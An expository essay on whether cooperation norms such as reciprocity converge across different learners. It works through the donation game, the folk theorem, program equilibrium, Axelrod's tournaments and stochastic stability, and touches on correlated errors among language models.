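# Cooperation norms as convergent features of multi-agent environments

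## Cooperation problems, norms and three meanings of convergence

People in many societies praise those who return favours, share fairly and stand by their group, and think badly of those who don't. Perhaps this is a fact about humans, who inherited the feelings and customs that served their ancestors in small bands. Or perhaps it is mostly a fact about the situation, and wherever creatures live together, can help or harm one another, and adjust their behaviour according to its results, some rules may work better than others. Learners with very different bodies and brains might then end up with the same rules. Biologists call this kind of outcome convergence. For example, birds and bats evolved wings separately, and their wings are alike because both had to push against the same air.

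Much of the case for convergence in morality comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Its standard model of a cooperation problem is very simple.

### The donation game

Ann and Ben are strangers who will meet once. Each can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Game theorists call this the donation game; they call helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection". With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, Ann's first:

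| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Ann doesn't know what Ben will do. If Ben helps, she gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If he refuses, she gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Either way, she gets 1 more by refusing, which is the amount she would give up by helping. The same is true for Ben, so both refuse and get 0, when both could have had 2. Neither has misunderstood anything, and talking beforehand wouldn't obviously help, since there is no penalty for breaking a promise here.

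An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual help is not an equilibrium, because Ann can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by refusing while Ben helps. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) notes that mutual refusal is the only equilibrium in a single round.

Refusal also spreads among individuals who don't reason at all, if those who earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that when everyone in a population of N plays everyone else, refusers earn on average c + b/(N − 1) more than helpers, whatever the mix of the two. The second term is there because helpers can't receive their own help. For 101 players the gap is 1.03. One refuser among 100 helpers earns 3 against their 1.97, and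 one helper among 100 refusers earns −1 against their 0.03. Refusers therefore gain ground at every step, while the population's average earnings fall from nearly 2 towards 0.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it does better than any rare alternative. Refusing to cooperate in the one-off game is evolutionarily stable. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, states more generally that natural selection opposes cooperation unless some mechanism, meaning some structure in how individuals interact, favors it. He names repeated meetings and reputation as two important mechanisms for humans.

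### What a norm adds

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they respond in some way to those who break it. A common habit isn't necessarily a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but not because they expect others to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and to believe that they should follow it too.

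Suppose Ann and Ben's group has the rule "help", and that anyone who is refused help may give up 0.5 to reduce the refuser's payoff by 2. If Ben helps and is ready to punish, Ann gets 2 by helping and 3 − 2 = 1 by refusing. Helping is now the better choice, and mutual help is an equilibrium.

This equilibrium is rather fragile. If Ann refuses, Ben loses a further 0.5 by punishing her and gains nothing, since they will never meet again. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) analyses a family of games with this structure, including a donation game with punishment, and shows how an equilibrium can fail to be evolutionarily stable. In a group where everyone helps, nobody has to punish, so members who wouldn't punish earn as much as the rest and their numbers can grow by chance. With the figures above, once fewer than half the group would punish,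 refusing becomes more profitable than helping and the norm breaks down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against explaining a norm by the problem it solves. The purpose a norm serves is usually not the reason it first appeared, and many norms last even though they are harmful or unpopular. So showing that a rule would be useful is not enough to show that any learner would find it.

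### Other problems that norms solve

Some problems involve no temptation to cheat. Two drivers who meet on a road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but may collide otherwise. This is a coordination problem, and either rule solves it. Sometimes the parties also prefer different outcomes. One may want to go to the boxing and the other to the ballet, though both would rather go together than apart. They can avoid negotiating every week by taking turns.

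Dividing a disputed good involves more conflict. Suppose two people each name a share of 10 dollars. If the shares add up to 10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. A split of 5 and 5 is an equilibrium. So is 9 and 1, because the person with 1 would get nothing by asking for more. Norms of fairness pick one of the many possible divisions, such as equal shares or shares based on need or work done, and people disagree about which.

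In contests over possession, one individual holds something another wants, and each would expect to lose more than they gain from a fight. The rule "the owner fights and the newcomer gives way" is evolutionarily stable because a newcomer who fights gets hurt, and an owner who gives way loses the item for nothing. The opposite rule, under which the newcomer fights and the owner gives way, is stable for the same reason, although a society that followed it would look odd because possessions would change hands at every meeting.

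Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues base their theory of morality, morality-as-cooperation, on recurrent problems like these. Most of these problems have several solutions, which complicates claims of convergence. Learners everywhere might need some rule of the road and some rule about possession without needing the same ones. Anyone who claims that norms converge therefore has to specify how finely they classify norms.

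### Natural abstractions, and three claims that people run together

A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because of the structure of the world, not the make-up of the learner. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the idea in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Temperature is an example. The gas in a room has far more molecules than anyone could track, but a single number, its temperature, captures nearly everything about one corner that helps to predict a distant corner. An alien physicist who had never heard of humans would presumably need temperature, or a concept that did the same job. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses temperature to illustrate formal conditions under which one mind's concept must be translatable into another's.

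It is much less clear whether reciprocity is like temperature. Wentworth framed his hypothesis around physical systems and treated it as an empirical claim that still needed testing. Learners can also share a concept because they are predicting the same local custom. Any learner that has to predict restaurant bills in New York needs the concept of a tip, but that is no reason to expect tipping in unrelated societies.

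Even if the concept were natural, that would answer only part of the question, because "learners converge on reciprocity" can mean that they come to act alike (convergence in behaviour), represent the same thing (convergence in concept) or care about the same thing (convergence in motive). Each can occur without the others.

According to *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, some butterflies, damselflies and social spiders retreat from a territory when they find a prior resident there, regardless of how well the resident can fight. This behavior is quite similar to the human rule of respecting possession, but it requires only a disposition to leave occupied places, not an idea of property or respect for it.

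The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the Ik of Uganda as an example of people who had the concept of reciprocity without the behaviour or the motive. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that during a famine they went out of their way not to receive gifts, and hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share. On his account, they understood the norm of reciprocity very well and used that understanding to avoid it. Other anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's account, but a swindler who presses a "free" gift on a tourist before asking for money also understands reciprocity without practising it or being motivated by it.

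Motive is the hardest to isolate, since nobody can want a thing without some understanding of it. Still, two people can share a motive while differing in both what they do and what they believe. A physician in 1700 and one today may both want the patient to live, but the first opens a vein to restore the balance of the humours, and the second prescribes an antibiotic to kill bacteria.

Most game-theoretic arguments directly concern only behaviour. If helping is beneficial because partners remember it, learners will tend to help, whether they care about their partners or only about the benefits. An agent that cares only about the benefits will stop helping when they stop. Extending the argument to the concept takes one more step, which is fairly plausible. A learner whose partners return favours can predict them better if it keeps track of who has done what for whom. No comparably short argument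 supports convergence on the motive. Humans seem to reciprocate partly because they feel gratitude and resentment, but a learner that remembers past interactions well and gives weight to future benefits might reciprocate without either.

### Independence

Suppose fifty learners all arrive at the same norm. How strongly that supports convergence depends on whether they got there separately.

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples. In about sixty-six of them, husbands or wives ceremonially avoided their in-laws, sometimes not even speaking their names. Tylor concluded that this custom was not a local whim, and he hoped to use such tables to trace customs to causes that act on all of mankind. Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the work, objected that peoples may share a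 custom because one borrowed it from another or because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Without ruling this out, Tylor could not tell how many independent cases his table contained.

A standard statistical formula gives a feel for the damage. If any two of n observations have a correlation of r, their average is worth only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent observations. For 350 societies and an r of just 0.05, that comes to about 19. Collecting more societies barely helps, because the figure can never rise above 1/r, which here is 20. (Real societies cluster by region and language, so no single r fits them all.)

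Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, found that geographic closeness and shared cultural ancestry frequently explained more than half of the variation between nations in measures of development and values. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations with controls for both, half of the estimates were compatible with no association. Among fifty highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8% included any such control. The paper is about correlations between national traits, not how widespread a norm is, but anyone who counts each nation as independent evidence for a norm makes the same mistake.

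Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, also have a problem of shared ancestry, because their makers train them on much of the same internet data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares how GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, forecast 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

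Shared errors are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, because two models may each have worked out a right answer independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models overlapped more in their mistakes, so better models may not be more independent. Independence is even harder to judge with norms, because there are no agreed correct answers against which to identify errors. When several models agree that people should return favours, we can't tell from their agreement alone whether each found a good rule or all of them learned it from the same books.

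When societies are related, the fact that they share a norm is weaker evidence that it is useful, but it is still evidence. If a dozen societies descend from one ancestor and have all kept a norm for thousands of years while changing nearly everything else, the norm probably has some advantage.

The kinds of evidence on cooperation norms vary widely in how independent they are. Mathematical theory doesn't sample learners. A theorem about the donation game holds for anything that faces those payoffs and meets the theorem's assumptions, but it is uncertain how often real creatures do. Simulated agents share no ancestry with humans, but the simulations have a lot in common with one another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the donation game as the canonical benchmark in work on reputation and social norms, and lists models since 1998 that kept its payoffs. When such models agree,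 some of the agreement may come from the shared game.

Ethnography and experiments on people cover many cultures but only one species. Even if they fully met Galton's objection, they could show only that a norm doesn't depend on one particular human history, not whether it comes from human nature or from the logic of the situation. Studies of other animals can partly separate these two explanations, and distant relatives are more useful than close ones. A trait that humans share with chimpanzees may have evolved once, in a common ancestor, while one they share with spiders very probably evolved more than once.

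Artificial agents that learn by trial and error, without human text, share no ancestry with any animal, though people still design their environments and choose what to reward. Language models are about as far from independent as a learner can be, since they learn from human writing, which is full of people praising, breaking and arguing about these norms. Philosophical arguments about what any rational agent would accept are meant to apply most widely, but the philosophers who found their premises obvious were all human, and may have done so for reasons specific to humans.

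## Repeated games: why cooperation can last, and why much else can too

Ann and Ben refused to help each other because they would never meet again. Most creatures that live together do meet again, so one that refuses to help today may not get help tomorrow.

### How much future is enough

Suppose Ann and Ben play the donation game round after round, with no fixed last round. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, which is to help until somebody refuses and then never help again. Whether this keeps them helping depends on how much later rounds matter to them. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. A payoff of 2 is worth 2δ now if it comes in the next round, and 2δ² if it comes in the round after that. δ can represent patience or the chance that there will be another round, since the arithmetic is the same.

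If both keep helping, Ann gets b − c in every round, which is worth

(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

If she refuses, she gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, and this rearranges to

δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can last only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.5, helping forever is worth 4 and refusing is worth 3. At δ = 0.2, helping is worth only 2.5, so Ann refuses. If δ is the chance of another round, a threshold of 1/3 means Ann and Ben need to expect only one and a half rounds in total.

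The threat also has to be believable. After a refusal, neither player can gain by helping someone who will never help again, so each would carry out the threat. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when no player can gain by changing strategy alone at any point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach.

Cooperation breaks down if both players know in advance which round is the last. Neither has a reason to help in that round, so neither loses future help by refusing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation here depends more on the game having no known end than on its being long.

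### The folk theorem

Mutual help under grim trigger is one equilibrium of the repeated game. Mutual refusal forever is another, at any discount factor. The folk theorem describes the others.

It uses two conditions. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them by averaging over outcomes of the single-round game. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves, whatever the others do. In the donation game that guarantee is 0, because a player can always refuse and the worst the other can do is refuse too. With Ann's average payoff first, the pairs that meet both conditions fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (2.67, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2.67).

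For two players, the theorem says this. Take any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their guarantee. Then there is some discount factor below 1 such that, at every higher one, a subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs. (The average gives later rounds less weight, and the exact version lets players act on a random event that both can see, such as a coin toss.)

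Game theorists knew a version of the folk theorem in the 1950s, but nobody published it, hence the name. In that version, everyone punishes a deviator as harshly as possible forever, but the punishers might not want to carry out the threat. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat, a permanent return to an equilibrium of the single round. This sustains any payoffs that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. Later in the 1970s, Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, showed that harsher threats could be credible, but their results covered only players who do not discount the future.

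Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a folk theorem for subgame perfect equilibrium. With two players, a deviation sets off a fixed number of rounds in which each player uses the strategy that most limits the other's payoff, after which they return to the original arrangement. Anyone who deviates during the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition, because the group may have to reward those who punish. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive identical payoffs, so that nobody can reward one without rewarding all. Each player can guarantee itself only 0, but every subgame perfect equilibrium gives each player at least 1/4.

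The donation game doesn't need this extra machinery. Mutual refusal, the equilibrium of the single round, already gives each player only the 0 they could guarantee themselves, so no threat can be harsher than Friedman's.

### An unfair equilibrium

Now suppose that Ben helps in every round and Ann helps only in every other round. Ann's payoff alternates between 3 and 2, an average of 2.5. Ben's alternates between −1 and 2, an average of 0.5. If either departs from this pattern, both stop helping forever.

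To see whether the arrangement can last, compare what each player gets by sticking to it with what they get by departing, in each kind of round:

| Player and round | Value of sticking to it | Value of departing | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, when she should help | (2 + 3δ)/(1 − δ²) | 3 | 0.26 |
| Ann, when she should refuse | (3 + 2δ)/(1 − δ²) | 2 | any |
| Ben, when Ann refuses | (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ²) | 0 | 0.50 |
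| Ben, when Ann helps | (2 − δ)/(1 − δ²) | 3 | 0.77 |

The last row sets the strictest condition. Starting from a round in which Ann helps, Ben expects payoffs of 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. Sticking to the arrangement is worth at least 3 to him when 3δ² − δ − 1 ≥ 0, which means δ ≥ (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. Ben is most tempted to quit in a round when Ann helps, because he can take her help without giving his own and avoid losing 1 in the next round.

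Above 0.77 this is an equilibrium in exactly the same sense as mutual help. Ben may resent it, but his alternative is 0.

Ann could get an even better deal. If she helps in a fraction p of the rounds and Ben helps in all of them, he averages 3p − 1 and she averages 3 − p. If both are patient enough, her helping in two rounds out of five is enough to keep Ben helping, which leaves him with 0.2 and her with 2.6.

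The steady unfair pattern above needs more patience than a fair arrangement, so fewer kinds of learners could sustain it, but some other unfair arrangements need no extra patience. Suppose Ben has to help once for nothing, as an entrance fee, before both settle into mutual help. Ben gets −1 and then 2 in every later round, which is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) to him. That is at least 0 once δ reaches 1/3, the same threshold as for mutual help without a fee. Such fees can also discourage cheating. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, describes online markets where a cheat can rejoin under a new name. If newcomers must first trade on bad terms, cheating is less attractive.

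### What repetition does and doesn't pin down

The theory still sets a minimum on how often Ann helps. If she helped in fewer than a third of the rounds, Ben would average less than 0 and would do better to stop helping. In general, with two patient players and nothing to exchange except help, each must help at least c/b times as often as the other does. This weak reciprocity follows from the payoffs alone, so it should hold for any two learners that respond well to their own interests. The donation game gives no comparable reason to expect them to help equally often.

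Even the floor no longer holds if the players can hurt each other. Suppose Ann can give up 0.5 to reduce Ben's payoff by 2, as in the punishment norm described earlier. She never helps Ben, and she hurts him in any round in which he refuses to help her. Ben gets −1 by helping and −2 by refusing, so he helps every time and receives nothing in return. Ann's threat is credible if Ben would stop helping for good once she let a refusal go unpunished. Punishing him then means giving up 0.5 to keep receiving 3 per round, which is worthwhile for any δ above 1/7. Extortion here therefore requires less patience than mutual help does.

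In larger groups, the theorem allows outcomes that are terrible for everyone. *Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, describes 100 prisoners who each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials. Everyone sets 99, and if anyone sets a lower number, everyone sets 100 in the next round. A prisoner who sets 30 makes the room 0.69 degrees cooler in that round but one degree hotter than usual in the next. Patient prisoners therefore leave their dials at 99, though they would all prefer a room at 30 degrees.

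### Existence is not selection

Many readers of the dialogue asked why anyone would start at 99. The objection is fair and applies to the folk theorem generally. The theorem shows which arrangements would last if the players were already in them and expected one another to continue. It doesn't show how players reach an arrangement or how often they would end up in each.

Some equilibria are also much easier to leave than others. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the dialogue, points out that the 99-degree version is not robust. If two prisoners choose 30 and stick to it, the room falls to 98.6 degrees even while the other 98 punish them by choosing 100, so the pair is immediately better off. But a 60-degree equilibrium could withstand any rebellion by fewer than 58 prisoners. Moderately bad norms might therefore outlast extremely bad ones.

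This kind of argument counts against wasteful equilibria, because players who would all gain by leaving one may manage to leave it together. It doesn't count against Ann's arrangement with Ben, because any change from their payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5 that helps Ben makes Ann worse off.

Experiments confirm that people do not always cooperate when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 subjects who played repeated games with the same basic structure as the donation game. A random draw after each round decided whether the game went on. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not.

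Much of the rest seems to depend on how risky it is to go first. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to refuse always. With b = 3 and c = 1, starting with help is then worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.5, not 1/3. In games that met a condition of this kind, 56% of subjects cooperated by the seventh game, against 16% in the others. For payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that experienced subjects would cooperate in the first round about 20% of the time when the chance of another round is 0.105, 50% when it is 0.5, and 81% when it is 0.895. So people respond to the chance of future rounds roughly as the theory suggests. But these numbers measure whether people cooperate at all, and they give little evidence about how people would share the gains when one player can hold out for more.

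Learners may also fail to find an equilibrium. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three players is computationally intractable in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. This result concerns the hardest games, and easier ones can have simple equilibria, such as grim trigger in the donation game. But it is a reason not to assume that learners in complicated environments will reach the outcomes the folk theorem allows.

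A convergence claim therefore needs a further reason why learners would settle on fair reciprocity. One possible reason is that evolution with occasional random mistakes favours some equilibria over others, which theorists study as stochastic stability. Another is the game theorist Ken Binmore's proposal that fairness norms exist to select an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that a known end to the game eliminates cooperation between perfectly rational players only if they are certain of each other's rationality. Suppose there is a small chance that a player is "crazy" and will punish others even when doing so is against their own interest. In a long enough two-player game, rational players then have reason to act as if the threat were real. By choosing which kind of craziness the players consider possible, a theorist can recover, approximately, any of the payoffs that the folk theorem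 allows, so a known end doesn't necessarily narrow the possible outcomes.

### Patience, observation and believable punishment

The theorem's conditions are demanding, and each one affects which norms can last. The discount factor already covers patience. Players must also believe that punishment will be carried out, and subgame perfection doesn't guarantee this. After one refusal under grim trigger, Ann and Ben each get 0 in every later round when they could each get 2, so both would gain by agreeing to ignore the refusal and cooperate again. If they expect to do that, the threat of punishment won't deter refusal. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games this possibility strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain.

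The donation game has a way around this problem. A player who refuses to help does penance by helping for one round without return, and then both go back to helping. The victim gets 3 in that round rather than 2, so has no reason to let the offender off. The offender gains 1 now by refusing but loses 3 in the next round, so the penance deters refusal when δ ≥ 1/3. Accepting the penance is worthwhile under the same condition. But patient players can also enforce the unfair arrangement this way, since Ann would want to collect a penance from Ben.

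Observation matters because real players make mistakes and see each other imperfectly. Suppose 5% of attempts to help fail, the helper loses c anyway, and both players see only whether help arrived. Under grim trigger, the first accident ends all help, on average after about ten rounds. The discount factor needed to sustain help rises only from 0.33 to 0.39, but patient players lose far more. With δ = 0.99, they could average 1.85 per round if they overlooked accidents, but they average 0.17 under grim trigger because nearly all of the future they care about comes after the breakdown.

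More forgiving strategies can fix this. Wolitzky recounts a 1994 theorem by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin for cases where everyone sees the same imperfect evidence. If that evidence lets players statistically detect deviations and tell one person's from another's, patient players can reach almost any payoffs that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the single round. Weak evidence is enough if players care enough about the future, because a large change in later payoffs can make up for a small change in the odds of getting caught. So noise shrinks the set of arrangements that moderately patient players can sustain, but very patient players can sustain nearly everything they could without noise, including unfair arrangements.

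Norms are harder to sustain in large groups whose members can't observe one another well. If villagers can judge overuse of a common water source only by the water level, random variation hides each person's tiny effect. Wolitzky describes several results, known as anti-folk theorems, in which players come to act almost as if there were no future when the group grows while patience and the amount of shared information stay fixed. In work with Takuo Sugaya, he found that the outcome depends roughly on how 1 − δ compares with the number of bits of information per player. Sustaining cooperation by punishing the whole group for a bad result is even harder, because the patience required rises almost exponentially with group size. In such cases players fall back on the selfish behaviour of a single round, so poor observation removes fair and unfair norms alike.

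Cooperation is easier to sustain when people observe their own partners closely. In one model, anonymous players meet at random, and anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too. Defection then spreads through the population until it reaches the person who began it, and fear of this can keep everyone cooperating. But Wolitzky argues that this mechanism is fragile. Once there is a small chance that a few players are irrational, communities need to punish particular people, which requires a lot of information about who did what.

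### Players who can read each other's programs

Computer programs might be able to cooperate without repeated play. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a game played once, in which each player submits a program to act for them and each program can read the other's text. Suppose Ann and Ben both submit "if the other program is identical to this one, help; otherwise refuse". Both programs help, and both players get 2. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program refuses and she gets at most 0. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium of the one-off donation game, and it doesn't depend on patience or memory.

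The same method can sustain nearly any other arrangement, including unfair ones. The shared text could say "if the programs are identical, Ben helps and Ann helps with probability one half; otherwise refuse". This gives Ann 2.5 and Ben 0.5 on average, and anyone who submits a different text still gets at most 0. Between ordinary players, this unfair arrangement needed a discount factor of 0.77, but it needs none here. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can reach exactly the payoffs that are individually rational and feasible through independent choices.

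These equilibria are brittle, since one extra space in a program is enough to make both refuse. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that tolerates differences in wording. It helps with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and does the same. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that eventually ends when one hits the ε case and helps, and the help then passes back up the chain. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, the strategy of helping first and then copying the partner's last move. Each extra bit of help a program gives reduces its player's payoff by c and brings back (1 − ε)b, so helping is best when 1 − ε ≥ c/b. Here 1 − ε, the chance of simulating one level deeper, plays the role of the discount factor.

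Oesterheld's program reaches fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and it doesn't extend well beyond two players, because each simulation can trigger several more. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) get around this by giving all the programs access to one shared random sequence, which keeps the simulations synchronized. They prove a folk theorem for any number of players, covering all payoffs that give each player more than that player can guarantee. Without the shared sequence, simulation-based programs can't reach all of these payoffs, but they can still reach a wide range of them.

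Reading each other's programs therefore makes the players' promises believable, but it doesn't determine what they should promise. If Ann submits the text that favours her and Ben submits the mirror-image text that favours him, the two texts differ, so neither program cooperates and both players get 0.

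## Which norms evolution and social learning select

The folk theorem allows far too many lasting arrangements to predict which ones a population will reach. Real populations reach theirs through a process in which strategies that earn more tend to spread and individuals occasionally try new ones. If this process led to the same few norms from many starting points, that would be a strong argument for convergence, because it requires so few assumptions about the learners.

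### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and readers of computer magazines to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a family of games that includes the donation game. In each round of the second tournament, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got 0. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63.

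Axelrod argued that tit for tat succeeds because it is simple, never defects first, retaliates, forgives, and doesn't try to outscore its partner. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) concluded more broadly that reciprocity can get started among defectors, thrive alongside many other strategies, and resist invasion once established. If all of this held generally, it would come close to proving that behaviour converges.

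Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the 63 programs and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's single run could well have had a different winner. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit for tat but can escape mutual defection, won 31%.

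A strategy's ranking depends more on which strategies it plays against than on luck. Entrants to the second tournament knew how well tit for tat had done in the first, and many submitted programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. On average, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came only 16th. The top places went to programs that researchers had trained by computer, which cooperated with one another and exploited weak opponents.

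Tit for tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating. Over a long match with occasional mistakes, each player in our donation game (b = 3, c = 1) averages a payoff of 1 per round instead of 2. Knight and colleagues found that when each move had a 1% chance of flipping, cooperation among the original programs fell to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead.

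The tournaments show that reciprocity does well among players who are mostly willing to reciprocate, but not whether a population would become like that and stay that way.

### Why no strategy is safe

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that the stability Axelrod had claimed for reciprocity doesn't exist. (A pure strategy is one that involves no randomness.)

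Suppose everyone plays tit for tat in the donation game, and each round has a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, so a match lasts four rounds on average. Two such players earn 8 each. A defector who meets one of them earns only 3, so defectors can't invade directly. But someone who always helps also earns 8, so the number of people who always help can rise by chance. A defector earns 12 from each of them. Once they make up more than 5/9 of the population, a defector does better than anyone else and defection spreads.

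A population of defectors isn't stable either. A player who refuses to help in the first round and then copies the partner's last move does as well as the defectors, because nobody ever helps. If enough of these players accumulate by chance, a newcomer who helps in the first two rounds can establish lasting cooperation with them.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call these two-step takeovers indirect invasions and report a theorem that they can upset every equilibrium of the repeated game. They also simulated populations of up to 1,024 players, in which mutation could make strategies more and more complicated. Large populations spent nearly all their time at equilibria but kept moving between cooperative and uncooperative ones. Because the theorem covers every possible strategy, they conclude that cleverer players would not escape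 the cycles. This suggests that even very intelligent learners would not settle on reciprocity for good, at least if they learn by imitation and selection.

Populations that cycle between cooperation and defection can cooperate a lot or very little. With an unlimited range of strategies, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, found that defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, allowed only three strategies (always defect, always cooperate and tit for tat) and found that a finite population could spend nearly all its time at tit for tat. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that this set is biased because two of its three strategies are cooperative. Adding the other strategies that respond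 to a partner's last move lowers cooperation slightly but noticeably.

Mistakes, which hurt tit for tat, can make other strategies stable. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd (1989) proved that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Mistakes keep producing the unusual situations in which lax players do worse than strict ones, so laxity can no longer spread without a disadvantage. The penance rule described earlier, under which an offender helps once without return, passes this test when the discount factor is above 1/3. Unconditional defection also passes, so Boyd's result supports the stability of reciprocity without giving it an advantage over defection.

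Reciprocity does have some advantage, because it can succeed with few reciprocators. With the payoffs above, tit for tat beats defection once it makes up more than 1/6 of a population containing only those two strategies, whereas defection needs more than 5/6. Bendor and Swistak proved a general version of this in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*. They reject part of Axelrod's account, but find that retaliatory cooperators need the smallest share of the population to stabilise, and that less efficient strategies need larger shares.

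The size of the benefit matters as well. Under win-stay, lose-shift, players repeat their last move if it turned out well and otherwise change it. Two such players recover from a mistake after one round of mutual refusal, and Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, found that the rule outperformed tit-for-tat in simulations with mutation. But it helps a defector every other round. The defector averages b/2 and each member of a cooperating pair averages b − c, so patient players using this rule can resist defection only if b is more than twice c. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, also give b/c = 2 as the usual threshold for high cooperation when players remember one round. They found that moderately frequent mutation lowers this threshold almost to one, partly because defectors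 do worse in a varied population.

### The stag hunt and the very long run

Because a population can cycle, we can ask where it spends most of its time. In a different game, the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, but the first is better for all.

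If a share p of the others hunt stag, hunting stag has an average payoff of 4p and is worthwhile only if p is at least 3/4.

Suppose 20 hunters share a valley. Each day, each hunter makes the choice that would have been best against the others' choices the day before, but has a 5% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. Suppose all of them hunt stag. If five make a mistake on the same day, each of the other 15 sees only 14 of 19 companions hunting stag, which is less than the 3/4 needed to make stag the better choice, and switches to hare. Within two days, barring further mistakes, everyone is hunting hare. Returning to stag takes 16 mistakes on one day. Five or more mistakes happen about once in 390 days, and 16 or more about once in 10¹⁷ days, so the hunters spend practically all of their time hunting hare and get 3 each instead of 4.

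An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the chance of mistakes shrinks towards zero. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that in two-strategy games like this one, the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one you would choose if you thought the other player equally likely to play either strategy. Against such a partner, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare 3, so the process selects hare. Peyton Young independently reached the same conclusion for these games in the same year.

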